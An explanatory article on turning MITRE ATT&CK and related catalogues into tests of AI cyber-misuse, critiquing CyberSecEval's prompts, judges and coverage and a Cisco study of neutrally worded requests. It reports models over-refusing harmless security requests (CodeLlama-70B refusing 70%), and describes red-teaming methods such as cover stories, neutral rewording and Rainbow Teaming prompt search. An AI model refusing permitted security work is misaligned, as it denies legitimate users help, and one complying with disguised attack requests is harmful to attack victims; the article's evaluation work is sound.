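# Building tests of AI misuse and cyber-offence from security knowledge bases

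## What security knowledge bases record and what a test set needs

Security knowledge bases are public catalogues of attack techniques, software weaknesses and known vulnerabilities. Each entry has an identifier and a description, so that an analyst at a bank and an engineer at a software vendor can be sure they mean the same thing. Since about 2023, people who evaluate AI models have also turned these entries into test sets. These measure whether a language model helps with an attack, whether it can carry one out, how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, and whether a monitoring system detects the misuse.

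Security knowledge bases are an attractive source for tests because they already list what attackers do, they are free, and they cover more than an evaluation team would come up with on its own. But experts wrote them to describe attacks and help people defend against them. A test also needs things that no knowledge base contains, such as a judgement on whether a model should answer a particular request.

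### The catalogues

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers have done in real intrusions. A tactic in ATT&CK is the goal of a step in an attack, such as moving through a network. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and some techniques have sub-techniques.

ATT&CK began as a tool for exercises. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, trace it to a "living lab" that MITRE set up in 2010 on a working part of its own corporate network. One team there imitated known attackers while another tried to detect them, and both needed a common list of behaviours. The first version, from September 2013, mainly covered Windows, and the public release in May 2015 had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. Its purpose is still defensive. MITRE (2026) described ATT&CK as a common language for defenders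 when it announced an advisory council for it.

Account Discovery (T1087) is a typical entry and the example used from here on. MITRE's *Account Discovery* (2017) defines the technique as an attempt to get a list of valid accounts, usernames or email addresses on a system or network the attacker has already entered. The attacker can later use the list for password guessing, targeted phishing and account takeover. The entry assigns the technique to the tactic Discovery and lists eight platforms, from Windows to cloud services. Its four sub-techniques cover local, domain, email and cloud accounts. It also lists eleven observed uses: three by named groups, five by specific software and three in specific campaigns. In two of the campaigns, the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to look for the accounts. The entry ends with two mitigations and a detection strategy, which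 describes what a defender might look for in system logs.

ATT&CK leaves out much of what can go wrong inside software, and Strom and colleagues refer readers to two other MITRE catalogues for that. CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) describes general ways of attacking software, with fields for an attack's prerequisites, the skill it requires and the weaknesses it exploits. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of weakness, from broad classes to specific mistakes, with their usual consequences and ways for developers to avoid them.

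A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is the public entry for one known vulnerability in one product. For example, the record for CVE-2021-44228, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, contains a short description, the affected versions and references. MITRE operates the CVE programme with US government funding, but software vendors and other authorised bodies write many of the records. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology copies the records into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and adds a severity score, standard product names and a CWE label to many of them. Administrators use this information to decide what to patch first.

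The identifiers link the catalogues to one another. A CVE record has a CWE label, the CWE entry names CAPEC patterns that exploit that weakness, and some CAPEC patterns correspond to ATT&CK techniques. Researchers have joined these links into a single graph, BRON. A path through it shows that a vulnerability could play a part in a technique, but is not evidence that anyone has used the vulnerability that way. A test builder who treats the path as ground truth (the labels or results that a test treats as correct) therefore makes a large assumption.

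MITRE ATLAS copies the layout of ATT&CK, but its subject is attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that MITRE created it because older security models do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for ATLAS, the September 2025 data had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. A new field rated the strength of the evidence behind each technique; "feasible", for example, means that someone has shown the technique to work in a research setting. A test of whether a chatbot will help someone break into a hospital's network starts from ATT&CK, because ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, such as the hospital's own chatbot.

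### Fourteen tactics, now fifteen

ATT&CK has separate parts for mobile devices and industrial control systems, but test builders mostly work from the Enterprise part, which covers ordinary computers, company networks and cloud services. Version 18 came out on 28 October 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for that month give it 216 Enterprise techniques and 475 sub-techniques, under 14 tactics:

- Reconnaissance: gathering information to plan an operation
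- Resource Development: acquiring the resources for it
- Initial Access: getting into the network
- Execution: running malicious code
- Persistence: keeping a foothold
- Privilege Escalation: gaining higher permissions
- Defense Evasion: avoiding detection
- Credential Access: stealing account names and passwords
- Discovery: working out what the environment contains
- Lateral Movement: moving through it
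- Collection: gathering the data of interest
- Command and Control: communicating with compromised systems
- Exfiltration: getting the data out
- Impact: manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data

MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in version 19, dated 28 April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). MITRE defines Stealth as hiding actions so that they look like normal behaviour. Defense Impairment means breaking security tools so that defenders can no longer see or trust what is happening. The current version, 20, dated 13 October 2026, has the same tactics as version 19, with 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in total (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026).

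The split matters to anyone who reuses an old test set. Stealth took over the retired tactic's identifier, TA0005, so an item filed under TA0005 in 2025 now points to a tactic with a narrower meaning, and no error message will appear. The security software company Elastic explains to customers in *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* how to find and correct the affected detection rules. Test sets need the same treatment, or at least a note of the ATT&CK version used. MITRE's *Version History* preserves the earlier releases, so later readers can check the items against the version noted.

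### From entry to test item

A test item consists of an input, a label or expected result, and a scoring rule. To make items from a catalogue, a builder selects entries, turns each into an input, attaches a label and chooses how to score the answer.

A builder who turns every ATT&CK technique into a test item will include some that are poor tests of a language model, such as Hardware Additions, which involves physically connecting a device. Other techniques belong to more than one tactic, so a score by tactic counts them more than once unless the builder assigns each to a single tactic. A more serious problem is that one item covers very little of a technique. Strom and colleagues warn defenders that a technique can have many procedures, meaning specific ways of carrying it out, that nobody can know them all in advance, and that nobody should treat ATT&CK as a checklist. For the same reason,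 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* present a way for defenders to measure how many implementations of a technique they can detect, in addition to counting techniques. A builder who writes one item about domain accounts on Windows and reports Account Discovery as "covered" has the same problem. ATT&CK is also not a representative sample of attacks, because it relies largely on public reports and most incidents never become public.

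Test sets differ in how they turn an entry into an input. From Account Discovery, a builder could write an exam question that describes an intruder compiling a list of logins on a server and offers four technique names to choose from. The same entry could become a request, with a user asking the model for a script that lists every account in a company's directory and marks those with administrator rights. For a sandbox task, the builder could set up an isolated network containing one oddly named account, give the model an ordinary user's access and ask it for the account's name.

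To test a classifier, the builder writes a pair of conversations. In the harmful one, a user mentions getting in with a stolen password and wants the list of accounts to decide whom to target next. In the benign one, an administrator wants the same list to close the accounts of former employees. The benign conversation is a hard negative, an innocent item that closely resembles a harmful one.

An exam question that follows the wording of an entry may test only whether the entry was in the model's training data, and it probably was. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) describes training data made by running public security sources through templates. The first stage alone produced about 153,000 instructions. One is a question about which skills a certain CAPEC attack pattern requires, with an answer that lists each skill and its level. A test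 builder who writes a template for the same field will produce nearly the same question. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, can therefore happen without anyone copying the test.

The tone of a test request is hard to get right because MITRE describes every technique as something "adversaries" do. A request that keeps that vocabulary is likely to be refused, while one that drops it may read like office work. A sandbox can leak the answer through a forgotten setup file or have a fault that makes the task impossible, so a builder should have a person solve the task first.

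### A technique label carries no intent

The catalogue helps the builder label some forms of test but not others. For the exam question, the technique's identifier can usually serve as the answer, though analysts sometimes disagree about which technique a behaviour belongs to. For example, MITRE files one group's practice of checking who had recently logged in to its victims' Linux machines under Account Discovery, but ATT&CK also has a technique named System Owner/User Discovery. If a question offered both names, both would be defensible answers, but only one would match MITRE's label. CWE labels on CVE records also contain errors, which affect tests of exploitation. For the sandbox task, the builder creates the ground truth by planting the account and hardly needs the catalogue.

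T1087 (Account Discovery) correctly labels what someone is asking to do, but it doesn't help here because it doesn't show whether they have permission. In the classifier pair, the burglar's and the administrator's conversations are both about Account Discovery and differ only in whether the person has permission.

Strom and colleagues, who developed ATT&CK, acknowledge that legitimate users also perform some of its techniques. They give the example of a standard Windows utility that displays a computer's network settings. ATT&CK includes it because attackers run it to learn about the network they have entered, but support staff also run it to find out why a connection has failed, so an alert on every use would be excessive. They say the same of logging in with a valid account, which is an ATT&CK technique and also how staff routinely start work. For account listing, *Account Discovery*, a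 page from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, advises defenders to view such events as part of a chain of behaviour and not in isolation.

An ATT&CK entry treats an action as malicious because an analyst knew from the incident that an intruder had carried it out. A chat request for the same action lacks that information, so the test builder has to put something in its place. The simplest substitute is to treat every request as one the model should refuse, but this counts a helpful answer to an administrator as a failure. Writing the circumstances into the conversation, as in the pair above, is better, but the label then describes what the text reveals and not who typed it, since a thief can claim to be an administrator. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as what people ask of a model becomes a poorer guide to how dangerous they are.

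### Scoring the answer, and what the score measures

An exam question has the simplest scoring rule, which is whether the answer matches the correct one. Guessing among four options yields 25%. Replies to requests are harder to score. A builder who searches them for stock refusal phrases will count a useless script as compliance and a reply that apologises and then explains every step as a refusal. Many builders therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that labels items or scores answers. It can read the whole reply, but it makes mistakes that someone has to measure against human readings. In the sandbox, an attempt succeeds if the model finds the planted name, but the final score depends heavily on the rule for repeated attempts. A model that finds the account once in ten tries has a success rate of 10%, or of 100% if one success in ten is enough.

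Requests, exam questions and sandbox tasks measure different things. Replies to requests give a compliance rate, which is the share of requests that a model does not refuse or, in some studies, the share it answers helpfully. A model with no knowledge of networks can have a compliance rate of 100%. Exam questions measure knowledge, but a model with a perfect score may still refuse every request or fail after two steps in a real network. The sandbox measures the ability to carry out a task, but a model that refuses to try scores zero, the same as one that tries and fails.

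Uplift is how much better, faster or cheaper an attacker does with an AI system than with the other tools available. Measuring it requires comparing results with and without the system, so no single test item can do it. Suppose an evaluator gives 20 novices the sandbox network and a search engine, gives 20 others the same plus the model, and counts how many find the planted account within an hour. If 14 succeed with the model and 11 without, the estimated uplift is 15 percentage points, but with groups that small, the difference could easily be due to chance. There is reason to expect little uplift for Account Discovery anyway, because operating systems come with publicly documented tools for listing accounts. A model could therefore pass every sandbox task on this technique and hardly change what an attacker can do.

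The distinction matters in practice because several AI companies have defined dangerous capability in terms of uplift. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) collected the companies' published thresholds as they stood at the start of the year. Amazon's threshold referred to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled person, beyond what publicly available research and tools provide. Magic, a start-up, included a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker would pay to discover new vulnerabilities. OpenAI defined its "High" level by what a model can do, such as automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Jackson and colleagues object that many thresholds rely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are weakly connected to evidence. A sandbox result bears fairly directly on a threshold like OpenAI's, but it has little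 bearing on Amazon's until someone has measured what the same person could do without the model.

### Counting a classifier's errors

The classifier pair measures detection, a property of the misuse classifier rather than the model it monitors. In a hypothetical example, a builder writes 1,000 conversations about listing accounts and other everyday matters, 100 of them harmful, and runs a classifier on them.

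| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful conversations that it misses, 20%. The false positive rate is the share of benign conversations that it wrongly flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%.

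The false positive rate depends heavily on which benign items the builder chose. If 100 of the 900 are hard negatives, such as the administrator closing old accounts, and 40 of the 45 false alarms fall among them, the rate is 40% on the hard negatives and about 0.6% on the rest. Without hard negatives in the set, the builder would have reported about 0.6% and released a classifier that blocks 40% of legitimate work like the administrator's.

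Precision depends in addition on how common misuse is. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false positive rate and $p$ the share of conversations that are harmful, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

In the test set $p$ is 0.1, but in actual use it is probably far lower. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same, precision drops from 64% to about 1.6%, so about 62 harmless conversations are flagged for every harmful one caught.

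## CyberSecEval: attack requests built from MITRE's attack categories

CyberSecEval, a suite of tests from Meta, includes 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, sorted by ATT&CK category. A model's score is the share of its answers that would help an attacker. Meta released the first version in December 2023, and Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, call the series the longest-running suite of cybersecurity benchmarks for language models. Newer models have replaced the ones tested in the early papers, so those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but evaluators were still using the same prompts in 2026.

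The first version also uses MITRE's CWE list to test whether models write insecure code. That half of the benchmark concerns bad advice to programmers, not misuse.

### From sentence fragments to 1,000 requests

The method in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) starts with a spreadsheet. Security engineers whose job is to attack systems filled it with three types of sentence fragment. A lead-up introduces the person asking, for instance as a researcher. A context states what kind of help the person wants, such as a piece of code. A technique reference names something an attacker does, such as scanning a network for open services.

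The team then combined every lead-up with every context and technique reference to form what they called base prompts. The paper gives three lead-ups, three contexts and two technique references as examples, which are enough for 18 base prompts. The team used Llama-70b-chat, one of Meta's own chat models, to rewrite the base prompts to be more complex and varied, which produced 100 prompts in each of ten categories. After looking through the set by hand, Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the rewritten prompts drew more varied and complex answers, on average, than the base prompts.

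This method takes little work, and to cover a new technique an engineer only has to write one more fragment. The drawback is that the 1,000 prompts are not independent. Two prompts with the same technique reference differ mainly in their framing, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse the other. With 1,000 independent prompts, the 95% margin of error on a rate near 50% would be about 3 percentage points. With related prompts it is wider, and the fewer technique references the engineers wrote, the wider it gets. The rewriting step varies the phrasing, but it also gives every prompt the style of a single model.

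The prompts have also been public since 2023, so a developer could train a model to refuse requests worded like them. This could improve the model's score without making it more likely to refuse attack requests worded differently.

### How two models mark the answers

The model under test answers each prompt three times. A program searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and counts a match as a refusal. If it finds none, Llama-70b-chat explains what the answer would mean for a cyberattack. CodeLlama-13b, a Meta model for programming, then uses the answer and this explanation to decide whether the answer is malicious. The final score is the share of all answers judged malicious.

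An answer counts as helpful only if it relates directly to the request and contributes significantly to completing it, through code or guidance. The score is therefore the stricter kind of compliance rate, in which an unhelpful answer, such as a useless script, counts the same as a refusal.

This makes it hard to interpret one of the main findings of 2023, that the CodeLlama models helped more often than the general-purpose Llama 2 models. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that CodeLlama can fulfil more requests because it is better at coding, and that it may also have had less safety training. These two effects can't be distinguished from the score alone.

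Llama-70b-chat helped write the questions and grade the answers, and the 2023 comparison covered seven models from the Llama 2, CodeLlama and OpenAI GPT families. It might have graded answers from the related Llama 2 and CodeLlama models more leniently, or more strictly, than answers from the GPT models. The published accuracy check doesn't show whether this happened, because it gives results by attack category and overall but not by model.

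### Correcting for the judge's errors

For that check, Bhatt and colleagues read 465 randomly chosen responses themselves. The automatic procedure had 94% precision and 84% recall compared with their readings.

On average across models and categories, the procedure flagged 53% of responses according to the paper's summary and 52% according to its results section. Since it missed more helpful answers than it wrongly flagged, the true rate must be higher. Let $q$ be the share of responses flagged and $t$ the share that are truly helpful to an attacker. The share that is both flagged and truly helpful equals $q \times \text{precision}$, and it also equals $t \times \text{recall}$. Therefore

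$$t = \frac{q \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}} = \frac{0.53 \times 0.94}{0.84} \approx 0.59$$

Starting from 52% gives 58% as the share of requests that the models of 2023 helped with, by the authors' own reading. The 465 responses are a sample, which adds an uncertainty of roughly 3 points either way.

Using this correction on individual models requires the assumption that the judge errs equally on all of them. Even a judge with completely consistent habits wouldn't have the same precision on every model, because precision depends on how common helpful answers are. A safer method uses the false positive rate $f$ together with the recall $r$:

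$$t = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

Based on the 2023 figures, the judge wrongly flagged about 8% of unhelpful answers. For $q = 0.53$, both formulas give 59%. For a more cautious model with $q = 0.28$, the first gives 31% and the second 26%. The judge therefore understates the compliance of permissive models and slightly overstates that of cautious ones, which makes models look more alike than they are.

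There is also some evidence that the judge's accuracy varies between target models. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes Rainbow Teaming, a method in which a language model repeatedly alters prompts to find ones that draw harmful answers. One run used CyberSecEval's ten categories and a judge modelled on CyberSecEval's. The judge scored the prompts' success rate at 100% on all four target models. Human experts put it at 94% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 92% for the CodeLlama model of the same size, but at only 80% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama. These error rates are probably higher than on ordinary prompts, because a search that keeps whatever the judge flags also collects the judge's mistakes, and the experts checked only one run. Still, the judge was wrong more than twice as often about the two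 larger models as about the two smaller ones, so a ranking based on its scores would have been unfair to the larger models.

These corrections all assume that the human labels are correct. Bhatt and colleagues call the definition of helpfulness "subjective and complex", and a second reader might have labelled some of the 465 responses differently. Researchers usually check for this by having several people label the same items independently and reporting how much they agree. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen sets of prompts that ask for malicious code, including the CyberSecEval series, and found no such agreement statistic for the refusal labels in any of them.

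### Ten categories out of fourteen

The ten categories are Reconnaissance, Discovery, Execution, Privilege Escalation, Persistence, Evasion, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, and Exfiltration. Evasion corresponds to the former tactic Defense Evasion.

None of the prompts cover four of the 14 tactics that ATT&CK listed for company networks at the time, although Bhatt and colleagues write that the prompts cover all ATT&CK categories. The missing tactics are Resource Development, which includes writing malware in preparation for an attack; Initial Access, which includes phishing; Credential Access, which includes stealing passwords; and Impact, which includes encrypting a victim's files for ransom. Bhatt and colleagues use that last example to explain why code can serve good and bad ends. A model could become much more willing to help with any of these four tactics, and its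 score might hardly change.

At least one label within the ten categories also looks wrong. The paper's sample technique reference for Execution describes crawling websites for information on an organisation, which belongs under Reconnaissance. One doubtful label is little evidence about the other prompts, but it is a reason to check the labels before comparing categories.

Every category has 100 prompts, so the overall score gives each the same weight. This matters because the models tested in 2023 treated the categories differently, helping most with Discovery and Reconnaissance and least with Evasion and Execution. Bhatt and colleagues say this is because Discovery and Reconnaissance requests are more ambiguous. However, their list of findings also states the opposite, that models comply less when a request could plausibly be innocent, and their paper of the following year repeats both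 claims. In *CyberSecEval 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in Meta's Llama 3 models, which mostly refused requests about privilege escalation and complied more often with requests about network reconnaissance, which the paper describes as less severe.

Suppose a model helps with 80% of Reconnaissance and Discovery requests and 20% of the rest. With equal weights for each category, its score is 32%. If half of the attack requests people send were about Reconnaissance or Discovery, it would help with 50% of them. An evaluator who cared mostly about severe harm would give those two categories less weight and get a score closer to 20%. Equal weighting is a convention, but choosing other weights requires evidence about harm or about what misusers ask for. Anthropic's records of real misuse provide some of the latter.

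### How openly malicious the requests are

Bhatt and colleagues argue that code by itself is neither malicious nor benign, since someone who encrypts a home directory may be protecting their own files or holding another person's to ransom. They therefore chose to focus on intent and test whether a model's safety training "holds up to openly malicious requests". This is a sensible approach because a technique label doesn't indicate intent. If a user announces a criminal purpose, the request can't be mistaken for an administrator's, and the test can treat refusal as correct.

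An attacker doesn't need to state a harmful aim, so a low compliance rate on requests that do state one reveals little about how a model handles discreet requests. Lukošiūtė and Swanda later asked about the same techniques in neutral words. Bhatt and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could hide a harmful aim in a series of innocent-looking smaller requests, which a test with one message per conversation can't detect.

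A more basic objection is that the printed examples aren't openly malicious. The three lead-ups introduce a researcher, a security analyst and a security tester. In two of the three contexts, the request is for something "benign". The finished prompt in the paper is a request for a script that moves through a *simulated* network. If these descriptions are true, the requests come from people who defend networks, and a model that helps them has arguably done nothing wrong.

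The examples may not be typical, but the builders' follow-up paper, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), concedes that many test prompts "could be equally construed as safe or unsafe". Its example is a request for help with scanning a network's ports, and port scanning is also one of the two technique references printed in the first paper. It is therefore doubtful whether the model should refuse some unknown share of the 1,000 prompts, and the 53% counts as failures some answers that a security professional would call ordinary assistance.

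### A second test for refusals of harmless requests

CyberSecEval 2, from April 2024, kept the attack prompts and added a separate set of requests that Meta's *Llama Protections* describes as "explicitly benign, even if they may appear malicious". These requests cover a wide range of topics, including cyberdefence. The false refusal rate is the share of them that a model refuses because it mistakes them for harmful requests. They are hard negatives, used here to test the model itself rather than a separate classifier.

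The new set of harmless requests helped separate models that refuse only harmful requests from those that refuse everything to do with security. Several models kept their false refusal rate below 15%, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70% of the harmless requests. Bhatt and colleagues note that, on the attack prompts, it complied much less than earlier CodeLlama models and came close to the best models of the time. Much of that improvement probably came from refusing security questions in general.

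Average compliance with the attack prompts also fell in 2024, from 52% to 28%, and the gap between the categories where models helped most and least shrank from 34 percentage points to 10. Bhatt and colleagues credit growing awareness in the industry, because models rarely refuse technical questions outright unless trained to. That is plausible, but the two averages come from different groups of models, so part of the fall may reflect the choice of models. The 2024 group included Llama 3 and Google's Gemini Pro, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that closed models such as GPT-4 may have had extra safeguards around them.

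The two tests also use different scoring rules. Meta's *MITRE and FRR Benchmarks*, the instructions for running them, shows that the false refusal test searches the answer for keywords and doesn't use a judge model. An evasive, useless answer therefore counts as acceptance if the request is harmless and as safe behaviour if the request is an attack, so a model that never refused and never said anything useful would get a perfect score on both tests.

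Wan and colleagues used the pair of tests to evaluate Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier that screens a model's inputs and outputs. When the classifier screened both, harmful compliance fell by 50.4% for the largest Llama 3 model and by 53.9% for the 70-billion-parameter one, so about half of the harmful answers still got through. This setting also produced a false refusal rate of 10%. Screening only the outputs lowered that rate to 2%, but the reductions in harmful compliance given here apply only when both are screened. The same paper reports a trial of Llama 3 with human participants, which belongs with the studies of uplift.

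### The same prompts in 2026

Meta still includes both tests in CyberSecEval 4, the current version of the suite, but it now recommends GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for both marking steps instead of the original Llama and CodeLlama models. The 94% precision and 84% recall were measured with the original pair, so they can't be used to correct scores from any other judge.

Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of ready-made evaluations, includes a version called *CyberSecEval 4* with all 1,000 attack prompts and 750 harmless ones. A run in April 2026 tested five models with GPT-4.1 as judge, but used only 23 attack prompts and 17 harmless ones to save money. The judge marked between one and eight of each model's 23 answers as malicious, and no model refused more than one harmless request. Eight out of 23 is 35%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 57%. Inspect Evals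 therefore presents the results as a check that the software works, not as a ranking.

Even this small run shows that models with the same score can behave differently. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave eight malicious answers, so they scored the same. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused ten of the requests, while GPT-5.4 refused none and gave 15 answers that the judge considered harmless. A developer who wanted to improve the score would have to do something different for each model.

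*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) uses all 1,000 prompts to compare open models before and after their safety training is removed. Halloran used GPT-4o as the judge and averaged over three answers per prompt. The six unmodified models helped with 59.0% to 98.1% of the requests.

The 98.1% result, from Llama-3.1-8B, is strange. The same model refused 98.4% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a separate set of 323 harmful prompts. Meta's own 2024 figures for the Llama 3 models ranged from 1% to 26%, in a summary that also covers a test of code execution. The CyberSecEval prompts, which mention researchers and simulated networks, may resemble ordinary security work too closely to trigger a refusal. Or GPT-4o may mark far more answers as helpful than a human reader would. Halloran's scores are compatible with either explanation, and deciding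 between them would require reading a sample of the answers.

A score that high also makes it hard to measure the effect of safety training. Removing that training raised one small model, Qwen3-4B, from 67.7% to about 98%, but moved Llama-3.1-8B by half a point or less because its score had almost no room to rise. An evaluator who looked only at Llama-3.1-8B would conclude that safety training had made no difference to how it handled cyberattack requests, even though the training clearly affected its results on StrongREJECT.

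In 2024, Wan and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first was more human checks of the judge, with a measure of how much the human readers agree, and the second was a panel of different models that decide by consensus. Both 2026 evaluations relied on a single judge model.

Some newer tests avoid a yes-or-no verdict. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI security company Gray Swan wrote 100 scenarios, 54 malicious and 46 dual-use, covering 163 techniques from ATT&CK's catalogues for company networks and industrial control systems. Each scenario names the concrete thing the attacker wants to obtain and has five to eight weighted criteria for grading the answer. The criteria include working code or commands and the details that make an answer usable against a particular system. A vague answer with the right vocabulary should therefore score low, and a reader who disagrees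 with a grade can see which criterion is in dispute. The labels also let an evaluator report dual-use and malicious scenarios separately, which CyberSecEval's 1,000 prompts do not allow.

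## Lukošiūtė and Swanda: the same techniques asked about in neutral words

Someone who has broken into a company's network can ask a chatbot why a script fails or how to search a folder, just as the company's own staff do. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (January 2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at Cisco, built a small test from questions of this kind. They compared how often models answer neutral questions about ATT&CK techniques with how often models answer the blunter prompts in other test sets. They also argued that none of these rates measures risk.

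### One task in two wordings

Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 prompts by hand, starting from common ATT&CK techniques, and paired each with what they call an intent. The intent reveals the attacker's goal, and the prompt asks for the same help without mentioning misuse. In one pair, the intent asks for help debugging code for HTML smuggling, which hides a malicious file in a web page to get it past a company's filters. The prompt includes the same code and asks only why it fails to save its output.

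Each prompt covers one small step, because Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to use a chatbot as programmers do, one problem at a time. The prompts name real products and programming languages, and some include a cover story, such as a claim that the user is a system administrator. For Account Discovery, an intent might be to learn how to find an administrator whose password is worth stealing, and the prompt might be a request for a script that lists a company's administrators.

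It is uncertain how closely this wording resembles what attackers type. In *(Work in Progress) Building evaluations for cybersecurity assistance*, a note on the project, Lukošiūtė explains that she and Swanda drew on how they ask chatbots for help with their own code and research. She also says the wording resembles requests that OpenAI had reported from hostile users, such as help with debugging a script. But she calls the test "tiny" and concedes that two people's habits are probably not fully representative.

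### Gaps in coverage

Defense Evasion has the most prompts, with 23, followed by Persistence with 18, and Discovery and Collection with 17 each. Reconnaissance has only three. A prompt can count towards several tactics, so the numbers add up to more than 100. Resource Development, Initial Access and Lateral Movement have no prompts, and the paper's breakdown leaves out Exfiltration and Impact. CyberSecEval also lacks Resource Development and Initial Access, so neither test covers phishing or malware preparation.

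Lukošiūtė and Swanda chose techniques for which they could write a detailed prompt and have a computer check the answer. They add that some requests make little sense outside a particular attack, since how to get into a network depends on the network. This second reason explains the gap in Initial Access better than the one in Resource Development, because a criminal can ask for help with malware before choosing a victim.

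The paper also divides the number of prompts for each tactic by the number of techniques, which gives between 5% and 16% for the tactics it covers. These percentages are poor measures of coverage because several prompts may concern the same technique and the technique counts look too high. The counts add up to 1,930, while even the later version 18 of ATT&CK had only 691 Enterprise techniques and sub-techniques. Some techniques belong to more than one tactic, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

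### Checking whether the answer is right

Compliance here means only that the model doesn't refuse. Lukošiūtė and Swanda measure accuracy separately. For some prompts, a program searches the answer for words or commands that a correct answer should contain. For others, the model has to write a script, and the program runs it in a container, an isolated environment that the tester can discard.

String matching can reject a correct answer that uses an unexpected method, or accept one that names the right tool but explains it wrongly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda read some of the answers themselves and found the marking reasonably accurate, but they give no error rate. The expected strings come partly from ATT&CK's documentation, so a model that has memorised ATT&CK has an advantage over one that knows an equally good method from elsewhere. Running the script avoids most of these problems, but it works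 only for questions that a script can answer.

### Results for three models of 2024

Lukošiūtė and Swanda ran the test on three models and compared the results with those from two other sets of prompts. One is the 40 cybercrime prompts from HarmBench, a general collection of harmful requests. A typical prompt asks how to break into someone's online accounts. The other is a sample of 100 ATT&CK prompts from CyberSecEval. All figures are percentages, with the standard error over five runs.

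| Model | Complied: HarmBench cyber | Complied: CyberSecEval sample | Complied: intents | Complied: neutral prompts | Correct: neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 ± 1 | 50 ± 1 | 64 ± 1 | 93 ± 3 | 55 ± 1 |
| GPT-4 | 13 ± 1 | 45 ± 1 | 68 ± 1 | 99 ± 1 | 52 ± 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34 ± 2 | 60 ± 13 | 81 ± 1 | 90 ± 1 | 33 ± 2 |

Newer models have superseded all three. Lukošiūtė's note gives the second model as GPT-4o, so the paper's label may be imprecise.

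The standard errors measure how much a score changes when the same prompts are run again. They don't account for the small number of prompts. If another author wrote 100 similar questions, Claude's 55% could easily be 10 points higher or lower, so its lead over GPT-4 isn't good evidence that Claude is more accurate. Both are probably more accurate than Gemini.

Refusals did little to limit these models' usefulness to an attacker. Gemini answered nine in ten of the neutral prompts but got only a third right. Lukošiūtė writes in her note that she isn't sure whether a higher or a lower score is better. A model that answers more of these questions correctly helps attackers more, but it also helps everyone else more.

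### How much of the gap comes from the wording

Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that commonly used prompts are too obviously malicious to represent real misuse. Claude's compliance rises from 8% on HarmBench to 93% on the neutral prompts, so a developer who looked only at HarmBench would think the model rarely helped attackers.

However, the two sets differ in more than wording. HarmBench's prompts are requests for whole crimes, while the neutral prompts are requests for small technical steps. Comparing the neutral prompts with the intents is fairer because both concern the same steps, and that gap is much smaller, at 29 percentage points for Claude, 31 for GPT-4 and 9 for Gemini. The gap between HarmBench and the intents is 56, 55 and 47 points respectively. More than half of the total gap is therefore between two sets that both reveal a bad purpose, and the size and seriousness of the requests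 may explain much of it. The comparison with the intents is still imperfect, since they leave out many of the technical details in the neutral prompts.

Later work supports the general point about wording. Golchin and Wetter's *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that the language in HarmBench and a similar set, AdvBench, is unrealistically overt. It concluded that newer models' low failure rates on these sets depend largely on that overt language.

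### Whether a helpful answer is a failure

One objection to treating the 93% as bad news is that some of the prompts give no sign of harm. If a user asks why a script doesn't save its output, a model that answers has done its job. Lukošiūtė and Swanda largely accept this. They concede that not all of their prompts are malicious and write that refusing such questions would often be excessive. They claim that refusals can't prevent this kind of misuse, because the model doesn't know who is asking. The objection doesn't undermine that claim, but it does mean that the neutral-prompt column shouldn't be read as a list of safety failures.

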